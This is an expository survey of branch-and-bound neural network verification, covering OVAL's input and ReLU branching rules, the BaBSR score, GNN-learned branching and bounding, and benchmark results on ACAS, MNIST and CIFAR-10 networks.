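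It won anyway because the number of subproblems can double with each level of splitting, so ten levels can multiply it by 1,024. If tighter bounds let a verifier discard subproblems a little more than ten splits earlier, they make up for being 1,200 times slower. On the same 20 properties, OVAL's methods needed far fewer subproblems than the older tools, which fits this explanation.

On an easy problem, the search tree stays small even with loose bounds, so the time spent computing tight ones is mostly wasted. This was true of CollisionDetection, where Planet and Reluplex did very well with loose bounds that they could compute quickly.

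### Smart branching and recomputed bounds

OVAL's three methods change one thing at a time, which makes it possible to see where the improvement on ACAS came from.

BaBSB and BaB differ only in how they choose the input to cut, so smart branching accounts for the whole gap between them. Bunel and colleagues call this gap a significant part of the total gain. BaBSB visited about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Ranking the cuts added no noticeable time, since five inputs require only ten fast bounds, and the average time per subproblem was lower for BaBSB.

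BaB splits inputs, while reluBaB splits ReLUs. This choice made little difference on ACAS, but on CollisionDetection it made one method much faster than the other, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The remaining gap, between reluBaB and Planet, is harder to interpret. Bunel and colleagues attribute it to the recomputed bounds, but reluBaB also samples inputs to look for counterexamples, and Planet's failure on every false property must account for some of the difference.

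A side experiment with mixed-integer programming, run entirely on Gurobi, gives better evidence on bounds. On ACAS, the solver was much slower with intermediate bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from the Planet relaxation. Both versions used the same solver and branching, so the quality of the bounds is the likely cause. Even the slightly looser encoding with a single constant M did worse on ACAS.

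### What makes a property hard

On PCAMNIST, problems became harder as the number of inputs grew from 5 to 784. Networks with wider layers also took longer to verify, as one would expect, because they contain more ReLUs that can be ambiguous.

Difficulty also clearly depended on the margin. Properties true or false by a wide margin were easy, and those close to the boundary were significantly harder. The example network shows why. Its Planet bound is 0.5 below the true minimum, whatever constant the last layer adds. If the constant were 0.6 instead of 0.25, the minimum would be 0.6 and the bound 0.1, which proves the property without a split. With a constant of 0.01, the property is still true but the bound is −0.49, so the verifier has to split until it has removed nearly all the error. With a constant of −0.1, every x below 0 is a counterexample, and random sampling finds one almost at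 once.

Nearly all the methods slowed down on the same problems. Bunel and colleagues take this as a sign that some properties are intrinsically hard, not just hard for a particular solver. MIPplanet was less regular, and they think this may be because Gurobi changes its strategy with problem size.

They also warn against generalizing from 27 networks. Changing the size of a network means training a new one, which changes more than its size. For example, the network with 5 inputs classifies 87.3% of test digits correctly, and the one with 100 inputs classifies 98.8%. A margin of 1000 may also be large compared with one network's range of outputs and small compared with another's. The experiment on margins avoids this problem because it can keep the same trained network and change only the constant at the end.

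### How far to trust the comparison

Reluplex and Planet solve their linear programs with GLPK, a free solver, and Bunel and colleagues left this unchanged. All the other methods use Gurobi, which is potentially faster, and the 2020 journal version cautions readers about this difference. It makes the running times hard to compare directly. Reluplex and Planet may in turn gain some speed from being written in C++, since OVAL's methods are written in Python, which is usually slower.

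This objection applies less to the subproblem counts. A faster solver solves each subproblem sooner but doesn't tighten the relaxation, so it can't explain why OVAL's methods needed so many fewer subproblems. The advantage of recomputed bounds and smart branching on ACAS is therefore probably real, but the exact speed-up over Reluplex is uncertain.

BlackBox's errors are more puzzling. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bunel and colleagues estimated from the graph that about 12% of BlackBox's CollisionDetection answers were invalid, and called such a rate unheard of for a commercial solver. The reviewer suspected that Gurobi was returning points where the output was exactly zero, as it did with the yes-or-no version of the mixed-integer encoding. But according to the journal version, BlackBox minimized the output, which should have prevented this problem. An appendix reports 100% accuracy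 for BlackBox on CollisionDetection, while the main results show it making errors, all on false properties. On the later synthetic TwinStream set, Reluplex wrongly reported counterexamples to several true properties.

Another reviewer wanted the paper to compare more branching rules. Integer programming already had many, and the reviewer pointed out that SCIP, a solver whose code researchers can modify, came with them built in. The paper compares BaBSB's rule with only two very simple ones, so it shows that a good choice of split matters but not that BaBSB's rule is the best available.

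The networks were also tiny, and a third reviewer asked for larger ones. Halving every side of the input box once produces 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for one that takes the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. BaBSB would then need 1,568 fast bounds to choose each cut. Recomputing all the intermediate bounds also becomes too slow when there are thousands of ReLUs. In the group's later tests on convolutional networks, reluBaB solved no properties within the time limit and BaBSB solved only some of the easy ones. The methods that did best on ACAS were therefore of little use for the image classifiers that OVAL most wanted to verify.

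### ACAS since then

ACAS is now an easy benchmark for the best verifiers. The field's annual competition still includes a version with 186 properties and a limit of 116 seconds for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that three tools solved all 186, proving 139 properties true and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The three were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University that computes the set of outputs a network can reach. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, solved all but one, and Vanderbilt University's NNV solved 110.

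Hardware accounts for some of this progress. The machine that ran nnenum had 64 virtual processors, and 116 seconds on all of them is about as much computation as two hours on a single core. But the tools rarely need the full time. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists each tool's time on each property. The quickest tool took under 1.5 seconds on each of a run of properties from the middle of the ACAS set, which is less time than BaBSB would have needed to complete its first subproblem in 2018.

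## BaBSR: choosing which ReLU to split in convolutional networks

The methods that did best on the aircraft networks split on inputs, which requires computing too many fast bounds when an image has 784 pixels. Each split also achieves less on images. In the first layer of the networks that OVAL tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each ReLU takes its input from a patch of at most 16 pixels. Halving the range of one of those pixels narrows the range of the ReLU's input by about 3% on average, and has no effect on ReLUs in that layer whose patches don't include the pixel.

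Splitting on a ReLU removes its triangle from the relaxation, and a large network has many more ReLUs than inputs. Bunel and colleagues consider the number of ReLUs the more important reason to split on ReLUs instead of inputs, since a verifier that splits only on inputs cannot use most of the available splits. The larger of their two MNIST networks has 4,804 ReLUs.

The verifier then has to choose among thousands of candidates, and strong branching is far too slow for that. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) timed it on a network of 3,172 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 ambiguous ReLUs. Trying 140 of them, with two linear programs each, took about 200 seconds, so trying all of them would take about half an hour per split. Replacing the linear programs with fast bounds would still require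 about 2,600 bound computations per split.

The 2020 journal version of OVAL's first paper introduced BaBSR, a method that needs less computation. SR stands for smart ReLU branching. BaBSR ranks all the ambiguous ReLUs in one backward pass through the network.

### Deriving the score from a fast bound

BaBSR's score estimates how much a fast lower bound would rise if the verifier fixed a given ReLU. The bound comes from Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. In effect, it replaces each triangle with the region between two parallel lines. For an ambiguous ReLU with input z between l and u and output h,

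s·z ≤ h ≤ s·z + g,

where s = u/(u − l) and g = −ul/(u − l). The upper line is the triangle's upper edge, and the lower one runs parallel to it through the origin. An active ReLU has s = 1 and g = 0, and an inactive one has s = 0 and g = 0.

The journal version's formulas contain misprints. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, restate them more cleanly. They work backward from the output and give each ReLU a number λ, which is minus the weight that its output h carries in the network's final output. In the last hidden layer, λ is minus the corresponding weight of the final layer. For earlier layers,

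λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀ(sₖλₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights that lead from layer k − 1 to layer k, and each ReLU's λ is multiplied by its own s. The calculation closely resembles the backward pass that computes gradients during training.

If λ is positive, a larger h lowers the output, so the worst case puts h on the upper line. If λ is negative, the worst case puts h on the lower line. Both lines have slope s, so the sign of λ decides only whether the constant g enters the bound. Let β be the ReLU's bias, the constant term in its input z. The lower bound is then

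(minimum of a linear function of the inputs) + (output bias) − Σ [sλβ + g·max(λ, 0)],

with one term in the sum for each hidden ReLU.

Now suppose the verifier fixes one ambiguous ReLU. If it makes the ReLU inactive, that ReLU's term becomes 0. If it makes the ReLU active, the term becomes λβ. With everything else unchanged, the bound rises by

sλβ + g·max(λ, 0) in the inactive half,  
sλβ + g·max(λ, 0) − λβ in the active half.

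The score is the absolute value of the smaller of these two numbers, and BaBSR splits the ReLU with the largest score. One backward pass is enough because the same values of λ apply to every candidate, and the verifier already has l, u and β. An exact calculation would need new backward passes for both halves of every candidate split.

In the example network, y = a − 2b + 0.25, so the λ values of a and b are −1 and 2.

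| ReLU | l | u | s | g | λ | β | Rise if inactive | Rise if active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

BaBSR therefore splits on b, which proves the property after two subproblems. Splitting on a first would have taken six.

### What the score leaves out

Fixing a ReLU changes its slope s, which changes λ for every ReLU in earlier layers and also changes the linear function of the inputs. The score counts neither effect. In the example, it predicts a rise of 1.5 in the half where b is active, but the linear program's bound rises by only 0.5. Making b active makes the output fall more steeply as x grows, which cancels most of the predicted gain.

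Fixing a ReLU can also tighten the intermediate bounds of other ReLUs and so shrink their triangles. The score ignores this effect too. Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by their experience that, when the weights within each layer are of similar size, the terms the score counts usually account for most of the improvement.

Because of this shortcut, the score depends on where zero lies on the input scale. Suppose the example network receives x + 1 instead of x, so that its input runs from 0 to 2. If the biases of a and b change to −1 and −1.5 to compensate, the network's outputs, l, u and the linear program's bounds stay the same. But the score of a rises to 0.5 and that of b falls to 0, so BaBSR would now make the poor split. This happens because the shift moves part of b's contribution from the bias term into the linear function of the inputs, which the score leaves out.

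In image networks, a shift in pixel values changes only the first layer's biases, but BaBSR often avoids splitting on that layer anyway because its weights are sparse. A convolutional layer with small patches is mostly zeros when written as an ordinary weight matrix. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting on the sparsest layer often barely improved the global lower bound, so when that layer is large, BaBSR doesn't split on it until the scores in other layers are small. In both MNIST networks, the sparsest layer is the first, which contains almost two-thirds of the ReLUs.

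When all the scores are close to zero, they are a poor guide to which split is best. The journal version suggests choosing at random in that case, with a preference for denser layers. De Palma and colleagues instead describe a backup score, g·max(λ, 0), where g is the greatest height of the triangle's upper edge above the ReLU's graph and λ measures how strongly an error there lowers the output. In the example, the backup scores are 0 for a and 0.75 for b, regardless of where zero is placed on the input scale.

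Recent experiments give some idea of how much is lost by scoring ReLUs only one split ahead, as BaBSR does. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, added a two-split lookahead to Marabou, which still offers BaBSR's score as one of its branching rules. For the first five levels of the search, their version tried splits on ten candidate ReLUs, followed each with a second split, and counted how many other ReLUs became fixed. After that it used BaBSR's score. It solved 47 of 235 properties defined by patterns of active ReLUs, compared with 30 for BaBSR's score alone. On four MNIST networks, the total solved rose only from 1,082 to 1,101 out of 2,000. Scoring only one split ahead thus seems to make little difference on digit classifiers, at least near the top of the search tree.

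### The tests on MNIST networks

BaBSR saves time computing bounds as well as branching. After a split, it sets the fixed ReLU's l or u to 0 and updates the other intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic or the Wong–Kolter method, whichever is tighter. It then solves one linear program for the subproblem's lower bound, whereas BaBSB could need hundreds. BaBSR also runs the real network on the input the linear program returns, since that input may be a counterexample.

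Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on two networks that they had trained to resist small changes to the input image. Each has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

| | Reduced network | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 1,226 | 4,804 |
| Properties | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Largest change per pixel, ε | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.14 to 0.175 |
| Time per linear program | 0.17 s | more than 2 s |

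Each property is adversarial robustness for one test image and one value of ε. Bunel and colleagues built the reduced network because the full one allowed too few splits within the one-hour time limit to judge a branching rule.

They began with an elimination round on the easy properties, defined as those that MIPplanet, the mixed-integer baseline, could solve within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and reluBaB solved none of them in that time. BaBSB solved some but did much worse than MIPplanet. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, did about as well as MIPplanet, and BaBSR did better.

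The reluBaB method failed even though it had the tightest bounds of all the methods that split on ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues conclude that, with limited computing power, good branching may matter more than a tighter relaxation. But reluBaB's linear programs may have been too slow for the test to show this. Even on the reduced network, solving two linear programs for each of 1,226 ReLUs, at 0.17 seconds per program, would take about seven minutes. That estimate is rough, since the programs for early layers are smaller and some ReLUs may need none, but reluBaB may not have finished a single subproblem in 100 seconds. The test shows that its bounds were too slow to compute on these networks, but gives little evidence about how many splits they would have saved.

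Bunel and colleagues then tested BaBSR, MIPplanet and ERAN on the full set of properties. On the reduced network, BaBSR did much better than MIPplanet on easy properties, but its lead shrank on harder ones, and MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest. ERAN came third. On the full network, BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet at every level of difficulty, especially on false properties, and ERAN came second. The researchers suggest that ERAN may have benefited from its tighter intermediate bounds, which take longer to compute.

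MIPplanet and BaBSR used the same fast intermediate bounds in these tests, so neither had an advantage from its bounds. This might have made MIPplanet a weak baseline, since tighter bounds had helped mixed-integer solvers on the aircraft networks. To check this, Lu and Kumar compared it with a newer mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, which differs mainly in how it computes those bounds. On 100 properties of their colour-image network, MIPplanet averaged 1,732 seconds and the newer verifier averaged 2,737.

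Lu and Kumar also compared BaBSR with Neurify, the closest earlier method, which ranks ReLUs by gradients. Neurify failed to finish 183 of 200 properties within two minutes. They had picked properties that BaBSR could solve in under a minute, which favours BaBSR, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

The tests in the journal version don't measure the effect of BaBSR's ReLU score on its own. Bunel and colleagues say BaBSR outperformed Planet and Reluplex because it ranks ReLUs and finds counterexamples early, but those tools also used different bounds and a different linear-programming solver. Comparing BaBSR with a version that chose ReLUs at random would have tested the score directly.

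### TwinStream and correlated ReLUs

The score is computed as if splitting one ReLU leaves the others unchanged. Bunel and colleagues built a set of 81 small networks, called TwinStream, in which that assumption is badly wrong. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network with random weights. Both copies receive the same input, and the last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The final output always equals that constant, so the property that it is positive is always true.

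The proof is obvious to anyone who knows how the network was built, but hard to find with the triangle relaxation. The relaxation treats each ReLU separately, so it can put one copy's ReLUs on the lower edges of their triangles and the other copy's on the upper edges, and then the two copies no longer cancel.

The score can rank equivalent splits differently when ReLUs are correlated. Let a and a′ both equal max(x, 0), with x between −1 and 1, and let y = a − a′ + 0.25. The score is 0 for a and 0.5 for a′. But the two ReLUs have the same input, so fixing either one fixes both, and the two splits would be equally good for a verifier that used this fact. BaBSR's intermediate bounds don't capture the dependence either, because both interval arithmetic and the Wong–Kolter method compute the bounds for these two ReLUs from the original range of x, which a split on a leaves unchanged. Weaker correlations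 cause a milder form of the same problem, because fixing one ReLU changes the possible range of the others.

MIPplanet did best on TwinStream, and the two methods that split on inputs did worst. Among the methods that split on ReLUs, BaBSR and reluBaB came last, BaBSR because its scores were misleading and reluBaB because its bounds were slow to compute.

The journal version doesn't explain in detail why MIPplanet won. The networks are small, with at most 25 hidden units per layer in each copy, and general solvers do well at that size. Gurobi, the solver behind MIPplanet, can also add cuts, which are extra inequalities that may constrain several ReLUs jointly. Lu and Kumar suspected that Gurobi added cuts before branching in their experiments. A cut that forced twin ReLUs into the same state would remove much of the difficulty, but nobody has reported checking whether Gurobi found one.

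BaBSRL, a variant of BaBSR, partly fixed this problem. After each split, it uses linear programs to recompute the intermediate bounds of the layer right before the split ReLU, and uses the fast methods for the other layers. The score is calculated from l and u, so better bounds improve later splitting choices as well as the relaxation. BaBSRL did better than BaBSR and reluBaB but worse than MIPplanet. Bunel and colleagues expected it to be the better option on large networks with correlated layers, but they tested it only on small ones. TwinStream's weights are also random, and trained networks may have much weaker correlations.

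### Slow linear programs and a fading score

Bunel and colleagues named two obstacles to verifying larger networks. The first was the time needed to solve linear programs. They mentioned a figure of five seconds per program for the full MNIST network, which allows about 700 programs an hour, or 350 splits. The reduced network took 0.17 seconds per program, which allows about 21,000 an hour. Lu and Kumar measured average times of 1.1 seconds on their network of 3,172 ReLUs, 4.9 seconds on one with 6,244, and 9.6 seconds on a deeper one with 6,756. Bunel and colleagues called for a solver that exploits the layered structure of neural networks, and suggested using graphics processors to get tighter intermediate bounds quickly.

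The second obstacle was the score, which they suspected became less accurate deep in the search. This would explain why BaBSR lost its lead on the hardest properties of the reduced network, where it had time for thousands of splits, but kept it on the full network, where it never made that many.

The results would look the same if BaBSR's score stayed equally good and MIPplanet simply slowed down on larger networks. Lu and Kumar's later tests on the same two architectures support this explanation at least partly. On the network with 1,226 ReLUs, MIPplanet averaged 411 seconds per property and BaBSR averaged 878. On the one with 4,804, MIPplanet ran out of time on 99% of the properties, while BaBSR averaged 1,888 seconds. Lu and Kumar had chosen the properties by searching for values of ε that BaBSR could only just solve within a time limit. Few of the properties were therefore easy for BaBSR,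 but it was guaranteed to finish, which exaggerates the contrast on the larger network. They concluded that commercial mixed-integer solvers could be the most effective tool for small networks.

OVAL later addressed both obstacles. For branching, Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. De Palma and colleagues later developed Filtered Smart Branching, which uses a modified form of the BaBSR score to shortlist candidate splits and then computes actual bounds to test them.

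## Learning where to split with a graph neural network

BaBSR ranks all the ambiguous ReLUs in one backward pass, but its score leaves out several effects of a split. Strong branching accounts for them by computing actual bounds for every candidate, but it is far too slow to run at every split. In a paper published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching in advance on a sample of subproblems and trained a second neural network to imitate its choices. For a network of 3,172 ReLUs, the trained model selects a split in about 0.02 seconds.

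Researchers in integer programming had already trained models to imitate strong branching, mostly with hand-designed features. The model closest to Lu and Kumar's was by Gasse and colleagues (2019), who represented an integer program as a graph of variables and constraints and updated all the constraints at once with the same parameters. Lu and Kumar thought this made poor use of a neural network's layered structure, so they designed a model that works through the layers in order.

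### The verified network as a graph

Their model is a graph neural network, or GNN. It takes a graph as input and computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each node from the node's own data and its neighbours' embeddings. The graph here is the network being verified. It has one node for each input, one for each hidden ReLU and one for the output, and its edges carry the network's weights.

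The data for a ReLU come from work the verifier has already done. They include its intermediate bounds l and u, its bias, the height g of its triangle's upper edge above zero input, and its input and output in the solution of the subproblem's linear program. For the example network, y = a − 2b + 0.25, with a = max(x, 0), b = max(x − 0.5, 0) and x between −1 and 1, they are:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
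| l | −1 | −1.5 |
| u | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias | 0 | −0.5 |
| g | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Input in the linear program's solution | 0 | −0.5 |
| Output in the linear program's solution | 0 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show the relaxation's error at b, which should return 0 for an input of −0.5.

The linear program also gives dual values, which measure how much the lower bound would fall if a constraint were slightly looser. Raising the upper edge of b's triangle by 0.01 would lower the bound by 0.02, so that edge has a dual value of 2. The upper edge of a's triangle has a dual value of 0, because the solution doesn't touch it.

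Every embedding has 64 numbers and starts at zero. In a forward pass, the GNN updates the embeddings one layer at a time, starting from the inputs. For each ReLU, it adds up the embeddings of the previous layer, weighted by the connecting edges, and multiplies the sum by u/(u − l). This factor is the slope of the triangle's upper edge, 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b. For an inactive ReLU the GNN uses 0, which blocks information from earlier layers, and for an active one it uses 1, which leaves the sum unchanged. Small fully connected networks then combine the result with the ReLU's own data.

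A backward pass does the same from the output to the inputs, and also multiplies the ReLU's own information by its dual values. Lu and Kumar used both directions because the size of a ReLU's triangle depends on the layers before it, and fixing the ReLU changes the triangles in the layers after it. After two rounds of both passes, another small network turns the embedding of each ambiguous ReLU into a score, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score.

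The GNN uses the same small networks at every ReLU, so its number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the network being verified. Lu and Kumar could therefore train it on one network and use it on a larger one.

### Measuring how good a split is

To learn from strong branching, the GNN needs a number that says how good each split was. Let L be the lower bound of a subproblem, which is negative if the verifier still has to split it, and let L₁ and L₂ be the lower bounds of the two halves. The relative improvement is

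m = [min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L] / (−2L).

It is 0 if the split improves neither half's bound and 1 if both halves reach a bound of zero or more. Replacing positive bounds with zero makes sense because the verifier discards a half once its bound is positive, so raising the bound further saves no work.

In the example, L = −0.25. Splitting on b gives 0.25 in both halves, so m = (0 + 0 + 0.5)/0.5 = 1. Splitting on a without recomputing the intermediate bounds leaves both halves at −0.25, so m = (−0.25 − 0.25 + 0.5)/0.5 = 0. If the verifier does recompute them, splitting on a also gives 0.25 in both halves, so m = 1. Whether b is a better split than a therefore depends on the bounding method, and Lu notes that the trained GNN relies on the same bounding method, features and kind of data as in training.

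The measure averages the gains in the two halves, whereas BaBSB, OVAL's earlier method for splitting inputs, ranked cuts by the worse half. Lu and Kumar also tried ranking by the lower bound alone and by the higher bound alone, but the average worked best.

Many splits are about equally good, and learning their exact order would be wasted effort. Lu and Kumar therefore sort the candidates into ten classes by m and train the GNN only on pairs from different classes. For a pair in which the better candidate scores s₁ and the worse one s₂, the penalty is

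max(0, 1 − (s₁ − s₂)).

It disappears once the better candidate leads by at least 1. In the example, the GNN would have to score b at least one point above a.

A network that imitated strong branching perfectly would pick the best split for the current step, but, as Lu points out, a series of such choices doesn't always lead to the smallest search tree.

### Training data from 565 images

Lu and Kumar took 565 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and picked a wrong label at random for each. The property to verify is that the correct label scores higher than this wrong one for every image within ε of the original. They set ε for each image by binary search, running BaBSR for up to 800 seconds on each attempt. BaBSR could solve most of the resulting properties.

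To save time, they ran strong branching on only about a tenth of each subproblem's ambiguous ReLUs. Some were those BaBSR ranked highest, and the rest were chosen at random to cover at least 5% of every layer.

The GNN also needs examples from different depths of the search, since subproblems change as the verifier fixes more ReLUs. For a quarter of the properties that BaBSR could solve, Lu and Kumar ran the whole search with strong branching. For the others, they alternated between a random number of steps, up to ten, with a fast rule and one step with strong branching, until they had about 20 examples or the search ended. They obtained 17,958 training examples from 430 properties and used 5,923 examples from the other 135 to check the GNN during training.

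### Falling back on BaBSR

The two halves of a subproblem usually have nearly the same features as the whole, so a GNN that picks a bad split is likely to pick another in each half, and the number of subproblems grows quickly.

To prevent this, the verifier computes m after each of the GNN's splits. If m is below 0.2, it also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps whichever split has the larger m. On average, it used the GNN's choice for 93% of splits on the original network, although on one property it used BaBSR's for 65%. Lu and Kumar don't report how the GNN performs without this check. Their baseline, BaBSR alone, has no such check, so part of the gain could come from the check itself.

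The fallback also produces new training data. When BaBSR's choice beats the GNN's in the same way at least twice, an online version of the method takes one small gradient step to make the GNN score BaBSR's choice higher and its own choice lower. The formula includes a term that should make this correction larger when BaBSR's split is much better, but as printed, the term doesn't depend on the GNN's parameters, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

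### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and Kumar tested the method on 1,666 new properties of the same network, with a one-hour limit for each. They called a property easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400 seconds, and hard if it took longer. BaBSR and the two GNN versions used the same bounds and differed only in how they chose splits. MIPplanet is the mixed-integer baseline from the group's earlier papers.

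| | Easy (467) | Medium (773) | Hard (426) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, average time | 545 s | 1,370 s | 3,128 s |
| MIPplanet, average time | 1,499 s | 2,241 s | 2,251 s |
| GNN, average time | 273 s | 592 s | 1,577 s |
| GNN with online learning, average time | 209 s | 556 s | 1,369 s |
| BaBSR, timeouts | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| MIPplanet, timeouts | 16.5% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| GNN, timeouts | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.6% |
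| GNN with online learning, timeouts | 0.2% | 0.1% | 18.3% |

The GNN needed about half as many branches as BaBSR on easy properties (286 versus 579) and 40% as many on hard ones. It chooses a split in 0.02 seconds, while solving a linear program takes 1.1 seconds, so running time falls almost in proportion to the number of branches. Online learning helped on about 60% of the properties.

The linear program's solution and dual values take the longest to compute of all the features, so Lu and Kumar trained another GNN without them. On a sample of 140 easy properties, verification took an average of 348 seconds with this GNN, compared with 269 with the full GNN and 430 with BaBSR. Using the intermediate bounds, weights and biases, it thus achieved about half of the full GNN's improvement over BaBSR on these properties, and more than half on harder ones. A verifier that doesn't solve linear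 programs could still use this version.

### The effect of choosing properties with BaBSR

BaBSR determined both which properties were in the test and which counted as hard, and this biases the comparison on hard properties in the GNN's favor. A verifier's running time depends partly on luck with its early splits, so a property where BaBSR's early splits were unlucky is more likely to be classed as hard. An equally good method would be faster on the hard group on average, because its unlucky splits would fall on other properties.

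MIPplanet's times suggest that the effect is real. BaBSR's average time more than doubled from the medium group to the hard one, while MIPplanet's stayed almost the same, so many of the hard properties were apparently hard mainly for BaBSR.

The easy group has the opposite bias, since it contains only properties that BaBSR solved within 800 seconds, but the GNN still halved the average time there. Pooling all 1,666 properties removes the bias from grouping, and gives averages of 1,589 seconds for BaBSR and 754 for the GNN. The exact factor of two is still uncertain because ε was chosen by BaBSR's limits, but that selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

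The selection also left out every property that BaBSR found to be false. The test therefore covers almost only proofs and gives little evidence about whether learned splits find counterexamples sooner.

oval-group's code repository for the paper includes all these properties, still sorted by BaBSR's solving time, and later papers and the verification competition reused them.

### Larger networks and other images

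The GNN also worked without retraining on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, a wide one with more units per layer and a deep one with more layers. Each property had a two-hour time limit.

| | Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Deep (6,756 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | 300 | 250 |
| BaBSR | 4,137 s | 4,016 s |
| MIPplanet | 5,855 s | 5,426 s |
| GNN | 2,368 s | 2,309 s |
| GNN with online learning | 2,179 s | 2,220 s |

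The GNN again needed about half as many branches as BaBSR. It timed out on 12.7% of the wide network's properties and 4.8% of the deep network's. Lu and Kumar's main results list no timeouts for BaBSR, which is probably a mistake. Their selection procedure allowed properties on which BaBSR had timed out, and in a separate test BaBSR timed out on three of 27 randomly chosen properties from each network.

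This kind of transfer greatly reduces the computation needed for training. A linear program takes almost nine times as long to solve on the deep network as on the original one, and the deep network has more ReLUs to test, so generating the same training set there would have taken at least nine times as long.

The GNN trained on CIFAR did not transfer to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. BaBSR beat it on all 20 properties tested on an MNIST network. Lu and Kumar had to make a new training set of 18,231 examples and train another GNN for digits, and its gains were smaller. On the smallest digit network, the new GNN reduced BaBSR's average time by 29%, or by 38% with online learning, but it was still slower than MIPplanet. On a wide digit network, the reductions were 19% and 40%.

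### What the training costs

At 200 seconds each, the 23,881 CIFAR-10 examples add up to about 1,330 hours of computing, or 55 days on a single processor core. Training the GNN on them took less than seven hours.

The GNN saved an average of 834 seconds per test property compared with BaBSR. At that rate, it would have to verify roughly 5,700 properties to save as much time as it took to produce its training examples. Someone who checks thousands of images on the same network, or on a family of networks trained on the same data, could save time overall. For a few hundred properties of an unfamiliar network, BaBSR would be quicker overall.

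De Palma and colleagues at OVAL soon developed an alternative, a hand-designed rule called Filtered Smart Branching that needed no training. They found that it performed competitively with learned branching.

### Learning to find counterexamples

The group applied the same kind of GNN to the other parts of branch and bound. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle and Kumar (2021) used one to search for counterexamples. Most attacks start from a random point in the input box and repeatedly take a small step in a direction given by the gradient. If a step leaves the box, they move the point back to the nearest point inside.

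The gradient describes the output only near the current point, so it can lead an attack the wrong way. Suppose the example network is changed to y = a − 1.8b − 0.05. Every x below 0 is now a counterexample, with y = −0.05. At x = 0.7, the output falls as x grows, so an attack that starts there moves right and gets stuck at x = 1, where y = 0.05. It would have to start again from a different point.

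Jaeckle and Kumar's attack, AdvGNN, takes each step in a direction that a GNN computes from the gradient, the intermediate bounds and information from a relaxation of the problem, rather than following the gradient itself. They trained it on 2,500 images to lower the margin of the correct label as much as possible over 40 steps, with more weight on the early steps. They also proved that AdvGNN can reproduce standard gradient attacks with suitable parameters.

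To test AdvGNN, Jaeckle and Kumar built a set of properties that are all just barely false. For each image, they ran a long search with a standard attack to find nearly the smallest ε at which an adversarial example exists. Each method then had 100 seconds to find an adversarial example. The table compares AdvGNN with the best of three existing attacks, a gradient method with momentum that they had strengthened with random restarts.

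| Network | AdvGNN, average time | AdvGNN, failures | Best existing attack, average time | Best existing attack, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 s | 9.4% | 40.4 s | 27.1% |
| Wide | 24.1 s | 18.5% | 31.1 s | 20.5% |
| Deep | 51.7 s | 43.2% | 60.6 s | 47.9% |

AdvGNN cut the average time by two-thirds on the network it was trained on, but by only 23% on the wide network. On the deep network it cut the time by 15%, even after 15 minutes of extra training on that network. It transferred much less well than the branching GNN. Jaeckle and Kumar left it to future work to build AdvGNN into a complete verifier, so these results don't show how much time it would save there.

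### Learning to compute lower bounds

Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar used a second GNN for bounding in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2021). Because a wrong bound could lead to a false proof, they had the GNN predict the multipliers of a dual problem, where any allowed choice gives a valid lower bound.

A version of this works by hand on the example network. The upper edge of b's triangle gives b ≤ (x + 1)/4, so y ≥ a − x/2 − 0.25. Since a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, it is also true that a ≥ tx for any t between 0 and 1. Therefore

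y ≥ (t − 0.5)x − 0.25,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −0.25 − |t − 0.5|. The best multiplier, t = 0.5, recovers the linear program's bound of −0.25. A less accurate prediction of t = 0.4 gives −0.35, which is looser but still correct. The verifier might then have to split more often, but it can't prove anything false.

The bounding GNN and a branching GNN each made verification faster on their own, and using both worked best. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar report that the combination halved the time and the number of branches compared with several other verifiers.

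### Learned branching in 2025 and 2026

The most recent work on learned branching uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trying them and receiving rewards or penalties. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) added reinforcement learning to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Their model chooses which ReLU to split and which of its two states to explore first. Its input features include scores from hand-designed rules such as BaBSR.

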